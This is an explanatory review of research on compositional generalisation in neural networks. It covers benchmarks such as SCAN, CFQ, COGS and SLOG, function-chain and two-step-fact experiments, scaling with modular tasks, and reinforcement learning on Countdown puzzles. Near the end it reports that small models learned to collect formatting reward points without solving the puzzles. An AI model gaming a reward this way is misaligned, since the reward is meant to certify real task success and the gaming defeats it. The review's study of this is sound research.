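SCAN's designers chose the held-out commands by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a calculation instead. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies. The network translates each question into a query for the database Freebase.

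A script generates the questions from 443 rules and records which rules it used. The rules are the atoms, and groups of rules applied together are the compounds. If the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

Let pₖ be the share of compound k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test. The compound divergence is

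1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9,

where the sum runs over all compounds. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. Atom divergence uses the same formula for atoms, with both exponents equal to 0.5.

Because the exponent on pₖ is small, a compound's presence in training matters more than its exact frequency. Suppose compound A makes up 10% of a test and compound B makes up 90%, and training contains only these two.

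| Share of B in training | Compound divergence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0% | 0.87 |

An algorithm builds a hard split by assigning questions to training or testing one at a time. It makes the compound divergence as large as possible (about 0.7 for CFQ) while keeping the atom divergence at 0.02 or less. Keysers and colleagues also applied the method to SCAN. They trained three networks from scratch, including a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

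| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Accuracy fell steadily as divergence increased. Across many CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%. Length still has some effect, because the training queries in the hardest splits averaged only 73% to 84% of the length of the test queries. The most common mistake was to leave out a clause, for example by ignoring "executive produced" in a question that also asked who edited a film.

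*-CFQ* (2020) reports that the link between divergence and accuracy also holds for networks designed for compositional generalisation. Divergence therefore predicts well how hard a split will be, but it does not show which kinds of combination a network cannot handle.

### New words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020) made this objection to CFQ and instead held out 21 specific patterns of English in *COGS*. In COGS, a network translates a sentence into a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the form records an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten.

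Eighteen of the patterns test lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a known structure where it has not appeared before. For instance, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three test structural generalisation. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training but describe subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The remaining two nest clauses or phrases at least three levels deep, after training on at most two levels.

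Networks that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right. On the held-out patterns, the transformer averaged 35%, a one-directional LSTM 32% and a two-directional LSTM 16%. All the correct answers came from the lexical patterns, apart from a few sentences with phrases nested exactly three levels deep. Training on 100 examples of each new word instead of one considerably improved results on the lexical patterns. A transformer five times as large did no better than the original.

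In 90% of the errors on deeper sentences, the network stopped too early, much as it did on SCAN's longer outputs. Deeper sentences are usually longer too, so these patterns test productivity as well as structure. The networks also failed at three to five levels of this kind of nesting, which people can understand.

A model that fails every structural test in COGS can still average 86%, because 18 of the 21 patterns are lexical. T5, a pretrained model, scored 83% overall, with 97% on the lexical patterns, 9% on nested phrases and zero on the other two structural patterns. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical tests as filling fixed templates, which is a much weaker ability than understanding new structures.

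*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore extended COGS with 17 structural patterns. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), six concern the depth of nesting, four the position of modifiers, six questions with words such as "who" and "what", and one the position of the missing word in a relative clause. The best transformer, pretrained ones included, reached 40.6% accuracy, while a parser with built-in grammatical structure reached 70.8%.

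Some of the COGS failures may come from the format of the answers. The answers are logical forms that label each person, thing and event with the position of a word in the sentence. Counting from zero, "burned" is word 2 in "The cake burned" and word 5 in "The cake on the table burned", so a network that understands the sentence could still write the wrong label. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of this format affect scores so strongly that they cast doubt on COGS as a test of meaning. For the nested sentences, however, Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of errors had the right structure but the wrong labels.

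### What raised the scores

Pretraining has made the largest difference. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmarks. Llama averaged 81.1% and Qwen 78.7% on the hardest CFQ splits, compared with less than 20% for the networks of 2019. Both fine-tuned models scored about 82% on COGS.

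Pretraining did not help on every test. On SCAN's longer outputs, Llama scored 11.9% and Qwen 18.4%, no better than the small recurrent network from 2018. On new uses of "turn left", they scored 69.0% and 78.1%, below that network's 90.3%, so models need not rank the same on both tests. The "turn left" comparison is not quite fair, because Lake and Baroni repeated the command on its own until it made up a tenth of all examples presented in training.

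Some of the gains from pretraining may come from combinations the models had already seen. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. They avoided it by giving language models every example and asking for a program that reproduces them. Each input was a string of four letters, with two options for each letter, and each letter determined four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. By their measure, a program that captures this rule needs a table of size 40, while one that lists all 16 answers needs 320.

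When each letter controlled one row, o3-mini's programs averaged a size of 47 and made almost no errors. When each letter controlled four scattered cells, the programs were still almost always right, but they averaged a size of 318 and in effect listed the answers. GPT-4o failed differently, writing short programs that got nearly every example wrong. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the o3-mini result shows why correct outputs alone are weak evidence that a model has found how the parts combine.

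Data augmentation adds artificial training examples that recombine pieces of real ones. In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, Andreas (2020) found fragments that occur in the same contexts and swapped them in other examples. This reduced the error rate on SCAN tests by as much as 87%. The method works because it adds some of the unseen combinations to the training data, so it is closer to improving coverage than to changing how a network generalises.

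Some specialised architectures have part of the solution built in. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a model that processes word order and word meaning separately, and that did much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Gordon and colleagues (2020) built in the assumption that words of the same type are interchangeable, which solved SCAN's new-verb tests. Neither approach gives a model new sentence structures, and Kim and Linzen noted in 2020 that there had been minimal progress on SCAN's longer outputs.

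The most successful systems on structural tests build in or learn grammatical rules. The parser that scored 70.8% on SLOG relies on hand-written rules for combining meanings. Wei's *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) scored 67.3% with a cellular automaton that learned its rules from data. Pretraining aimed at grammar can also help. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trained two models to transform sentence structures before training them on SLOG. On sentences with clauses nested in the middle to a depth of five or more, the models scored 8 and 14 percentage points higher than T5.

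### Practice at learning new words

A different approach is to train a network on recombination itself. Lake and Baroni did this in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. "Dax" might stand for a red circle in one task and a green one in the next. In each task, the network received a few worked examples and then had to interpret new phrases. Because it could not rely on meanings memorised from earlier tasks, it had to infer each word's meaning from the examples and apply it to the new phrases.

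Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people who learned the same kind of invented language. The people answered correctly about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. Both also made similar mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one symbol. But the training data deliberately included these kinds of mistakes, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network reaches its answers the way people do.

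The same method brought errors below 1% on SCAN's new-verb split and the lexical part of COGS, but it failed completely on SCAN's longer outputs and COGS's structural patterns.

One objection is that the network practised the same kind of generalisation that the test measures. Lake and Baroni can reply that the language in the human comparison was new to the network, and that people have practice too, since children spend years learning new words and using them in new sentences. The result is a good answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn because it shows that a standard network can behave systematically without built-in symbolic rules, but it does not show that ordinary training produces this ability. An and Du accordingly describe it as systematicity in networks optimised specifically for compositional skills. The failures on longer outputs and new structures suggest that the practice helped only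 with the kind of recombination it covered.

### Rewarding the whole answer

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each token of a correct answer, given the tokens before it. Fu and Liu tested whether rewarding whole answers works better. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the model writes eight answers to each training question. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The simple reward is 1 if an answer is entirely right and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gives partial credit for the right parts and the right arrangement. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

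| Test | Fine-tuning | Simple reward | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CFQ, average of hardest splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B also improved on every test, and its best score on SCAN's longer outputs was 22.7%. Most of the improvement on these came from commands whose outputs were only slightly longer than the longest in training.

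Reinforcement learning mainly made models better at choosing among answers they could already produce. Fu and Liu sampled Llama's answers at random on SCAN's longer outputs. The first answer was correct 11.0% of the time after fine-tuning and 23.9% of the time after reinforcement learning with the composite reward. At least one of ten answers was correct 23.8% and 24.4% of the time, respectively. The fine-tuned model ranked common patterns from its training data above the correct answer. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

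### When the parts affect each other

In SCAN, "jump" produces the same action whatever words surround it, and the command specifies what to do and in what order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that both features make recombination too easy, and that many studies rely too heavily on longer outputs to test generalisation. Their task, TranSGrid, avoids all three problems.

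The model receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to write a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. The actions shift a row or column, swap it with its neighbour, or rotate a 2 × 2 block. Different sequences can be equivalent, so any sequence that works counts as correct. Later actions can partly undo earlier ones. For example, rotating one block clockwise, then an overlapping block clockwise, then the first block back changes the positions of only four digits, so it is hard to tell from the final board that three actions took place.

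Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers of 1 million to 88 million weights from scratch on 30 million random sequences of one to nine actions. The ordinary test uses new random sequences of one to twelve actions. The TranSGrid test covers the same lengths but includes up to three patterns of actions that largely cancel out. The table shows the share of problems that the largest model solved.

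| Test | Actions | First answer | Any of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1–12 | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 1–12 | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Easy part | 1–4 | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Medium part | 5–8 | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| Hard part | 9–12 | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant with actions on separate areas | 1–12 | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant with all but the last action supplied | 1–12 | 65.3% | 78.4% |

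The low score on the hard part is partly a failure of length generalisation, because three-quarters of its problems have solutions longer than any in training. The medium part is better evidence about compositional generalisation, because all its solutions are within the range of lengths seen in training. The model solved only 54.3% of the medium problems, compared with 97.7% of a separate set of ordinary problems with one to nine actions.

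In the first variant, Qi and colleagues moved the actions to separate areas of the board in problems with up to nine actions. The solutions stayed just as long, but the score returned almost to the ordinary level, so overlapping actions must cause most of the difficulty. This variant does not show why, because separating the actions both prevents interference and leaves clearer traces of each action on the final board, which makes the actions easier to infer.

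The second variant supplies every action except the last, much as a SCAN command specifies what to do. Qi and colleagues conclude that this also restores scores to roughly the ordinary level, but that is true only when the model gives eight answers and needs just one to be correct. With one answer, the largest model reached 65.3%, well short of the ordinary 79.6%. The model also had to write only one action instead of a whole sequence, which could explain part of the improvement.

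The coverage of the training data may matter here, as it did for "jump" in SCAN. Random training sequences seldom contain the cancelling patterns that TranSGrid deliberately includes, so the models had few examples to learn from. More varied training data could therefore narrow the gap between the two tests without a change in the network.

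## Known functions applied in a new order

Coverage is easier to study when the experimenter writes every training example. In one such setup, a network receives a string and a list of functions to apply to it in the order given. Suppose "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The table shows two chains of these functions applied to the string "planet".

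| Chain | After one function | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, filter, shift | aelnpt | ae | bf |
| Shift, sort, filter | qmbofu | bfmoqu | ou |

A network that has learned the three functions and how to chain them should be able to apply them in any order. Most of the networks in these experiments are small transformers trained from scratch.

### Final answers and intermediate results

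In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to apply chains of five functions. Each function was a lookup table that replaced every symbol in a string with another symbol. Each position in the chain could hold one of its own four lookup tables or a function that left the string unchanged, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. The researchers trained some transformers on the result of every function in the chain and others, here called answer-only transformers, on just the final string.

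After training on about 30 to 100 chains, the step-by-step transformers carried out almost all 3,125 correctly. Training on the functions one at a time was not enough to achieve this. Answer-only transformers failed to generalise even when trained on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains.

A step-by-step transformer only has to apply one function at a time to the string it has just written, while an answer-only transformer has to apply all five functions in a single pass through its layers. If an answer-only transformer stores function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can compute F then G. To compute G then F, it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. Ramesh and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for answer-only transformers, but training did not produce them.

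If any function can appear in any place, the number of possible chains rises to 21⁵, or about 4.1 million. Step-by-step transformers trained with each function only in its usual place did not generalise to these chains. Adding 100 chains with functions out of place to the training data helped only partly.

### Different chains that do the same thing

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported successes of answer-only transformers come from the choice of test chains. They call two chains equivalent if both give the same output for every input. For example, "sort, filter, shift" and "filter, sort, shift" are equivalent, because sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels gives the same result as doing these two steps in the reverse order. If one of these chains is in the training data and the other is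 in the test, a network can pass the test with a function it learned in training.

Two chains can also give the same output for only some inputs. "Sort, shift" and "shift, sort" give the same output unless the string contains a z, which shift turns into an a. For random strings of six different letters, their outputs match 77% of the time.

Pruthi and colleagues measure the overlap between training and test as the share of test chains that have an equivalent in training. Their cleanest experiment has no overlap, because it uses six random lookup tables and no two orders of these compute the same function. Answer-only transformers learned the training chains perfectly and applied them to new strings with 90% to 100% accuracy. They scored 0% on new chains, whether the chains had two functions or six, while step-by-step transformers were almost perfect.

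Answer-only scores rose to nearly perfect when the chains also included do-nothing functions. A chain of six lookup tables and one do-nothing function has seven equivalent versions, because the do-nothing function can go in any of seven places. When 80% of chains are randomly chosen for training, the training set includes five or six of these versions on average. In a controlled experiment, transformers needed about four or five versions in training to get the others right.

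Another experiment used string functions, including sort, filter and shift. To find equivalent chains of functions, Pruthi and colleagues ran 1,000 strings through the chains and linked any two whose outputs matched often enough. They then assigned each group of linked chains entirely to training or entirely to testing. The table shows answer-only accuracy at each threshold for linking chains.

| Match required for a link | No test chain has an equivalent in training | Every test chain has one |
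|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The middle column fits the idea that transformers reuse chains from training. In the 50% row, no training chain matches a test chain on half the strings or more, so a network that always reused the closest training chain would score below 50%. The transformer scored 28%. The scores in the 25%, 75% and 95% rows are also below the corresponding limits.

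This experiment is less well controlled than the one with lookup tables, because groups of linked chains tend to share their last functions. For example, most chains in one group end with shift, so keeping that group out of training also removes many chains with that ending. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar endings.

Equivalence also does not explain every success of answer-only transformers. Ramesh and colleagues combined one of 25 lookup tables with one of 25 ways to rearrange the positions in a string. After training on 250 combinations, answer-only transformers could carry out all 625. If the 25 functions of each kind are all different, no two combinations compute the same function, so the transformers could not have relied on equivalent combinations seen in training. A lookup table changes the symbols and a rearrangement changes their positions, so a network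 can do both at once. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this independence matters.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that answer-only transformers fail whenever a chain computes a new overall function. Given this exception, that seems too broad. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that they fail when one function in the chain needs the result of another.

They also suspect that Ramesh and colleagues' scores for answer-only transformers on lookup tables were too high, because the average seems to include training chains. Training used 2,000 of the 3,125 chains, so a network that had memorised only those would score at least 64% on such an average. If so, the answer-only transformers failed more severely than reported.

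### Functions in unfamiliar places

Module coverage describes how fully the training chains include each function in the positions and next to the neighbours it has in the test. Coverage is incomplete if, for example, test chains start with sort but no training chain does, or if filter comes directly after sort in the test but never in training.

To measure differences in place, Pruthi and colleagues compare each function's share of a place in training, p, with its share in the test, q. The divergence for that place is

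Σ q ln(q/p),

where the sum runs over the functions, and the overall measure is the average across places. Suppose sort comes first in 90% of training chains and 10% of test chains, and shift comes first in the rest. The divergence for the first place is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. It would be zero if the shares were equal, and infinite if the test put a function where it never appeared in training. A similar formula compares the shares of neighbouring pairs.

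Accuracy fell steadily as the positions of functions in test sequences diverged from those in training, for both step-by-step and answer-only transformers. Among step-by-step transformers, those with absolute position encodings were more sensitive to this divergence than those with relative encodings. When the functions were lookup tables, changing which functions were adjacent reduced accuracy only slightly until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

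Making some functions rare in certain places also reduced the number of distinct chains, from 360 to 50 in the most extreme case. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other transformers on equally few chains without this bias. Coverage still affected accuracy, though less for the string functions than before.

Step-by-step transformers did well on chains of other lengths only when those lengths were close to the training length. But shorter chains were padded with more do-nothing functions, which moved the other functions to less familiar positions. The experiment therefore does not separate the effects of length and coverage.

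Equivalent chains can also cause problems for step-by-step transformers. With the string functions, these transformers sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results but still gave the right final answer. With lookup tables, where no chains were equivalent, accuracy on the final answer exactly matched accuracy on the whole solution.

### Code and examples in a prompt

Pruthi and colleagues also tested a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, on predicting the output of short programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes several solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function in different ways. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. They then fine-tuned the model on four solutions each for none, five or all nine of the problems, together with other programs, and kept the total amount of data constant.

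Accuracy improved substantially when the training data included other solutions to the test problems, but usually only a little when it did not. Replacing function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just linking names to outputs. A model can therefore seem to follow the steps of unfamiliar code when it has already learned what the code computes. This evidence is weaker than the result for lookup tables because the solutions also differed in length, structure and the libraries they used.

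Pretrained models can also be poor at combining skills shown by examples in a prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on combinations of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. Accuracy rose with more examples of the combination but usually fell with more examples of the separate tasks. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each separate task rose from 2 to 30.

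The models often carried out only one of the two tasks. They had to work out from the prompt what the tasks were and that they should be combined, unlike models that practise composed tasks in training, for example through reinforcement learning. They may therefore have failed because they did not recognise that the tasks should be combined, rather than because they were unable to combine them.

### Two-step facts

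To name the birthplace of someone's spouse, a model has to look up the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. If it answers immediately, it has to do both in one pass through its layers, as an answer-only transformer does when it applies a chain of two functions.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 random facts about them. They trained transformers from scratch on every fact by itself and on two-step questions that used only about 95% of the facts.

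Transformers fitted the training data after about 14,000 training steps. Up to then, they had answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions correctly, even when the questions used facts from the 95%. With about 50 times as much training, accuracy on these questions became almost perfect, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. The transformers still failed on questions that used the other 5% of facts, even after 2 million training steps.

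Wang and colleagues attribute the late improvement to a difference in how much the two solutions have to store. Training included 7.2 two-step questions for every fact in the 95%, or about 274,000 questions. Memorising these along with the 40,000 facts means storing about 314,000 items. A network that chains two lookups needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network memorises first, but training also penalises large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

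The experiments support this explanation. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the transformer had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities and facts while keeping that ratio constant did not speed up generalisation.

To see how the trained transformers found their answers, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the internal state with those from another question and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers looked up the intermediate entity, such as the spouse, and the upper layers looked up the final answer. The network can therefore use a birthplace in the second step only if it is stored in the upper layers, and training does not reward storing it there unless a training question uses it in that step. A network may therefore answer a direct question about a fact correctly but be unable to use that fact in a two-step question.

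The same kind of transformer did generalise to unpractised facts when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it needed to store each fact only once. The success with lookup tables and rearrangements was similar, in that neither function needed the other's output first.

### Replacing long training with better coverage

A possible remedy is to use the same weights in every layer, so that a fact stored once is available at both steps. Wang and colleagues found that this improved generalisation to unpractised facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their transformers with shared weights still needed about a million training steps before they reliably answered questions about unpractised facts.

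Better coverage made most of this training unnecessary. He and colleagues added training questions that combined each unpractised fact with a practised one, using the unpractised fact in the same step as the test would. Within about 300,000 training steps, the transformers could answer new questions that combined two of these unpractised facts. Like the transformers trained for longer, they did this by finding the intermediate entity in their middle layers.

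A network's accuracy can rise late in training even if it has not learned this method. When He and colleagues added only questions that used the facts in the second step, accuracy again improved late in training, but the transformers did not reach their answers through the intermediate entity.

The method also generalised only partly to new facts. He and colleagues taught the trained transformers 2,000 more facts without any two-step questions about them. The transformers could often use a new fact in the first step straight away, but they failed when the new fact was needed in the second step, even though they had found the right intermediate entity. Sharing weights between layers is therefore not enough to make every stored fact usable in both steps.

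### Modules that add together

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report a more optimistic result for networks that answer directly. They built tasks from modules, each of which is a table of weights. A task selects a few modules, gives each a strength zₖ between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up. Its output for a list of 16 numbers, x, is

Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

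where Θₖ is module k, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table of weights shared by all tasks. The model under test receives x and a description of the task and has to predict the output.

The number of possible tasks grows quickly with the number of modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, even before varying the strengths. Redhardt and colleagues mainly used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with no built-in division into modules.

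Networks generalised better to new combinations when they trained on more tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks also did better. The number of training tasks needed for good generalisation grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks, and transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain networks. The results also held for tasks that involved moving around a grid according to several combined preferences.

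A larger network can memorise more, so size does not obviously help with new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a compact general solution exists, in which the number of units needed grows in proportion to 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of modules and ε is the largest allowed error. Doubling the number of modules therefore at most roughly doubles the units needed, while the number of ways to choose three modules can rise almost ninefold.

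The proof constructs such a network. Its first layer adds up the selected modules, which takes a number of units proportional to M. Later layers multiply the resulting weights by the inputs, using the identity

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

The network then only has to compute squares, which it approximates with short straight lines. With n lines between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so ten lines keep it below 0.003. The same units work for every combination of modules. The proof does not show that training will find this solution.

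### Which combinations must be in training

Redhardt and colleagues tested how the choice of training tasks affects generalisation, using 16 modules with three in each task. The table illustrates their findings with a smaller example that has four modules, A to D, and two in each task.

| Training tasks | Coverage | Effect on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A+B, B+C, C+D | Every module appears, and all are linked | Generalisation is possible |
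| A+B, B+C, A+C | D never appears | Worse |
| A+B, C+D | Two groups never mix | Worse |
| Many tasks with A, B and C, but only one with D | D is rare | Worse |

If modules from two groups are never combined in training, different sets of modules can give identical outputs on every training task but different outputs on A+C. The training data then do not determine the right answer for A+C, so a larger network or more examples of the same tasks cannot guarantee it. It did no harm for a few modules to appear especially often, provided the others were not too rare.

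Redhardt and colleagues also checked whether a trained network represents the parts of a task separately. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the module strengths from the activity of the network's hidden units, and tested it on new combinations. The scores in the table are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average.

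| How the network received the task | Strengths predicted from the description | From hidden units | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Strengths scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, the network turned a description that was hard to read with a linear formula into one that was easy to read that way. Networks that generalised poorly had less readable hidden units, even when they received the strengths as a list, so separating the parts in the input does not ensure good generalisation. The experiments showed a correlation between readability and generalisation, but did not test whether making the hidden units more readable would improve generalisation.

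### How much scale explains

The experiments on the number of tasks do not fully separate scale from coverage, because adding tasks usually also adds new combinations of modules. The experiments on network size are clearer and show that size helps when the training tasks already cover the modules well. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, similarly found that in vision the diversity of the data matters more than its amount.

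Scale did not fix the failures on chained functions and two-step facts. Pruthi and colleagues found similar results with 3-layer and 12-layer transformers. Wang and colleagues found that transformers still could not use unpractised facts in two-step questions when the network was larger, or when there were more facts at the same ratio of questions to facts.

The results probably differ because Redhardt and colleagues' modules add together, so a network can combine them all at once, whereas a lookup table in a chain, or the second fact in a two-step question, depends on the result of the previous step. The success with added modules is therefore weak evidence that a larger answer-only network would learn to chain functions in a new order.

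Coverage is also hard to check outside artificial data. Redhardt and colleagues could list every module and decide which ones appeared together. Developers who train a model on ordinary text have no such list, so they cannot tell in advance which combinations are missing from their data.

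## Skills combined through reinforcement learning

A pretrained language model may perform two tasks separately and still fail to combine them, even when its prompt includes examples of both. Developers often train such models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether these rewards teach a model to combine its skills or mainly make it better at choosing among answers it could already produce. Fu and Liu found the latter with navigation commands.

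As in Fu and Liu's experiments, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that score above average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Countdown puzzles

Many studies test for new combinations by asking a model to combine more skills than it did in training, which also makes the problem longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two changes with a number puzzle called Countdown. The player gets some numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, a solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The innermost division gives 2⅔, the subtraction gives ⅓, and 8 divided by ⅓ is 24. The solution forms a tree:

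```
      ÷
     / \
    8   −
       / \
      3   ÷
         / \
        8   3
```

Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). Expressions that differ only in order, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B), count as one pattern, so a model cannot pass a test on new patterns by rewriting a familiar one. There are 18 patterns with three numbers and 96 with four. Puzzles larger than those in training test length generalisation, and unseen patterns of the same size test compositional generalisation.

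An existing set of Countdown puzzles was unsuitable because its puzzles were mostly simple sums. Of the 114 patterns, 18 could not be used to solve any puzzle in a sample of 10,000. Park and colleagues therefore chose a pattern first, then looked for numbers that fitted it, which gave most patterns 4,000 training puzzles each.

Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. A correct solution earned 0.9 points and a correctly formatted answer earned 0.1. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-weight model, which made 32 attempts at each puzzle.

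| Numbers in the puzzle | At least one of 32 right, before training | At least one of 32 right, after | Average accuracy, after | All 32 right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 66% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 4 (in training) | 20% | 94% | 81% | 56% |
| 5 | 3% | 68% | 39% | 12% |
| 6 | 0% | 45% | 18% | 2% |

The model clearly improved on puzzles larger than those in training, but solving a puzzle once in 32 attempts doesn't mean it can solve that puzzle reliably. If all six-number puzzles were equally hard, an 18% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success on almost every puzzle. The model solved only 45% of them at least once, so every attempt failed on more than half. On the others, it was right about 40% of the time. This is useful when a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, but not when someone asks once and can't check the answer.

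The results also leave out failed training runs. Of the three runs at this model size, the averages include two, and the six-number results include only one of those two. Small models often learned to earn the formatting points without solving the puzzles, and some never recovered.

### A family of missing patterns

To test new combinations at familiar sizes, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data of the 1.5-billion-weight model. They also removed 14 four-number patterns that contain it or turn into it when part of the expression is worked out. For example, A ÷ (B + C) + D becomes A ÷ B + C after the addition in brackets.

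The table shows how often the model correctly used some of these patterns on puzzles designed for them. Each pattern had ten puzzles, and the model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, so the maximum for a pattern is 10,240.

| Missing pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A ÷ B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A ÷ B + C) × D | 4 | 147 |
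| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 0 | 21 |

The model therefore learned to use patterns that it had never practised, although some of them remained rare. Before training, it could already write most of them. It produced A ÷ B + C 1,335 times across all the test puzzles, but seldom on puzzles that this pattern could solve. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model when to use the pattern rather than how to write it.

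The model still needed varied training data. When Park and colleagues trained it on a random half of all patterns, all three runs got past the formatting shortcut, and average accuracy on four-number puzzles was 68%. With 30% of the patterns, only one run in three succeeded. No run succeeded when the training data contained only three-number puzzles, or when it left out the patterns that subtract or divide by a three-number expression.

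### When the harder part comes last

In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the subtraction and the second division are both to the right of the first division. Other patterns have two operations on the left, or one on each side. The table shows how often the model answered correctly when it used a four-number pattern of each shape with division as the last operation.

| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
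|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Harder part on the left | (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Harder part on the right | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the need to look ahead. A language model writes from left to right, so in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) it has to write "8 ÷" before the part that must equal ⅓. When the harder part is on the left, the model can write it first and then choose an operation that suits the result.

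They tested this explanation by having the 3-billion-weight model write each operation before both of its parts, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). The model then had to look ahead whichever side was harder. The gap between left and right mostly disappeared, while balanced patterns remained easier. This supports the explanation, but the original gap was large only for the smallest model. With subtraction in place of division, the 7-billion-weight model did slightly better when the harder part was on the right.

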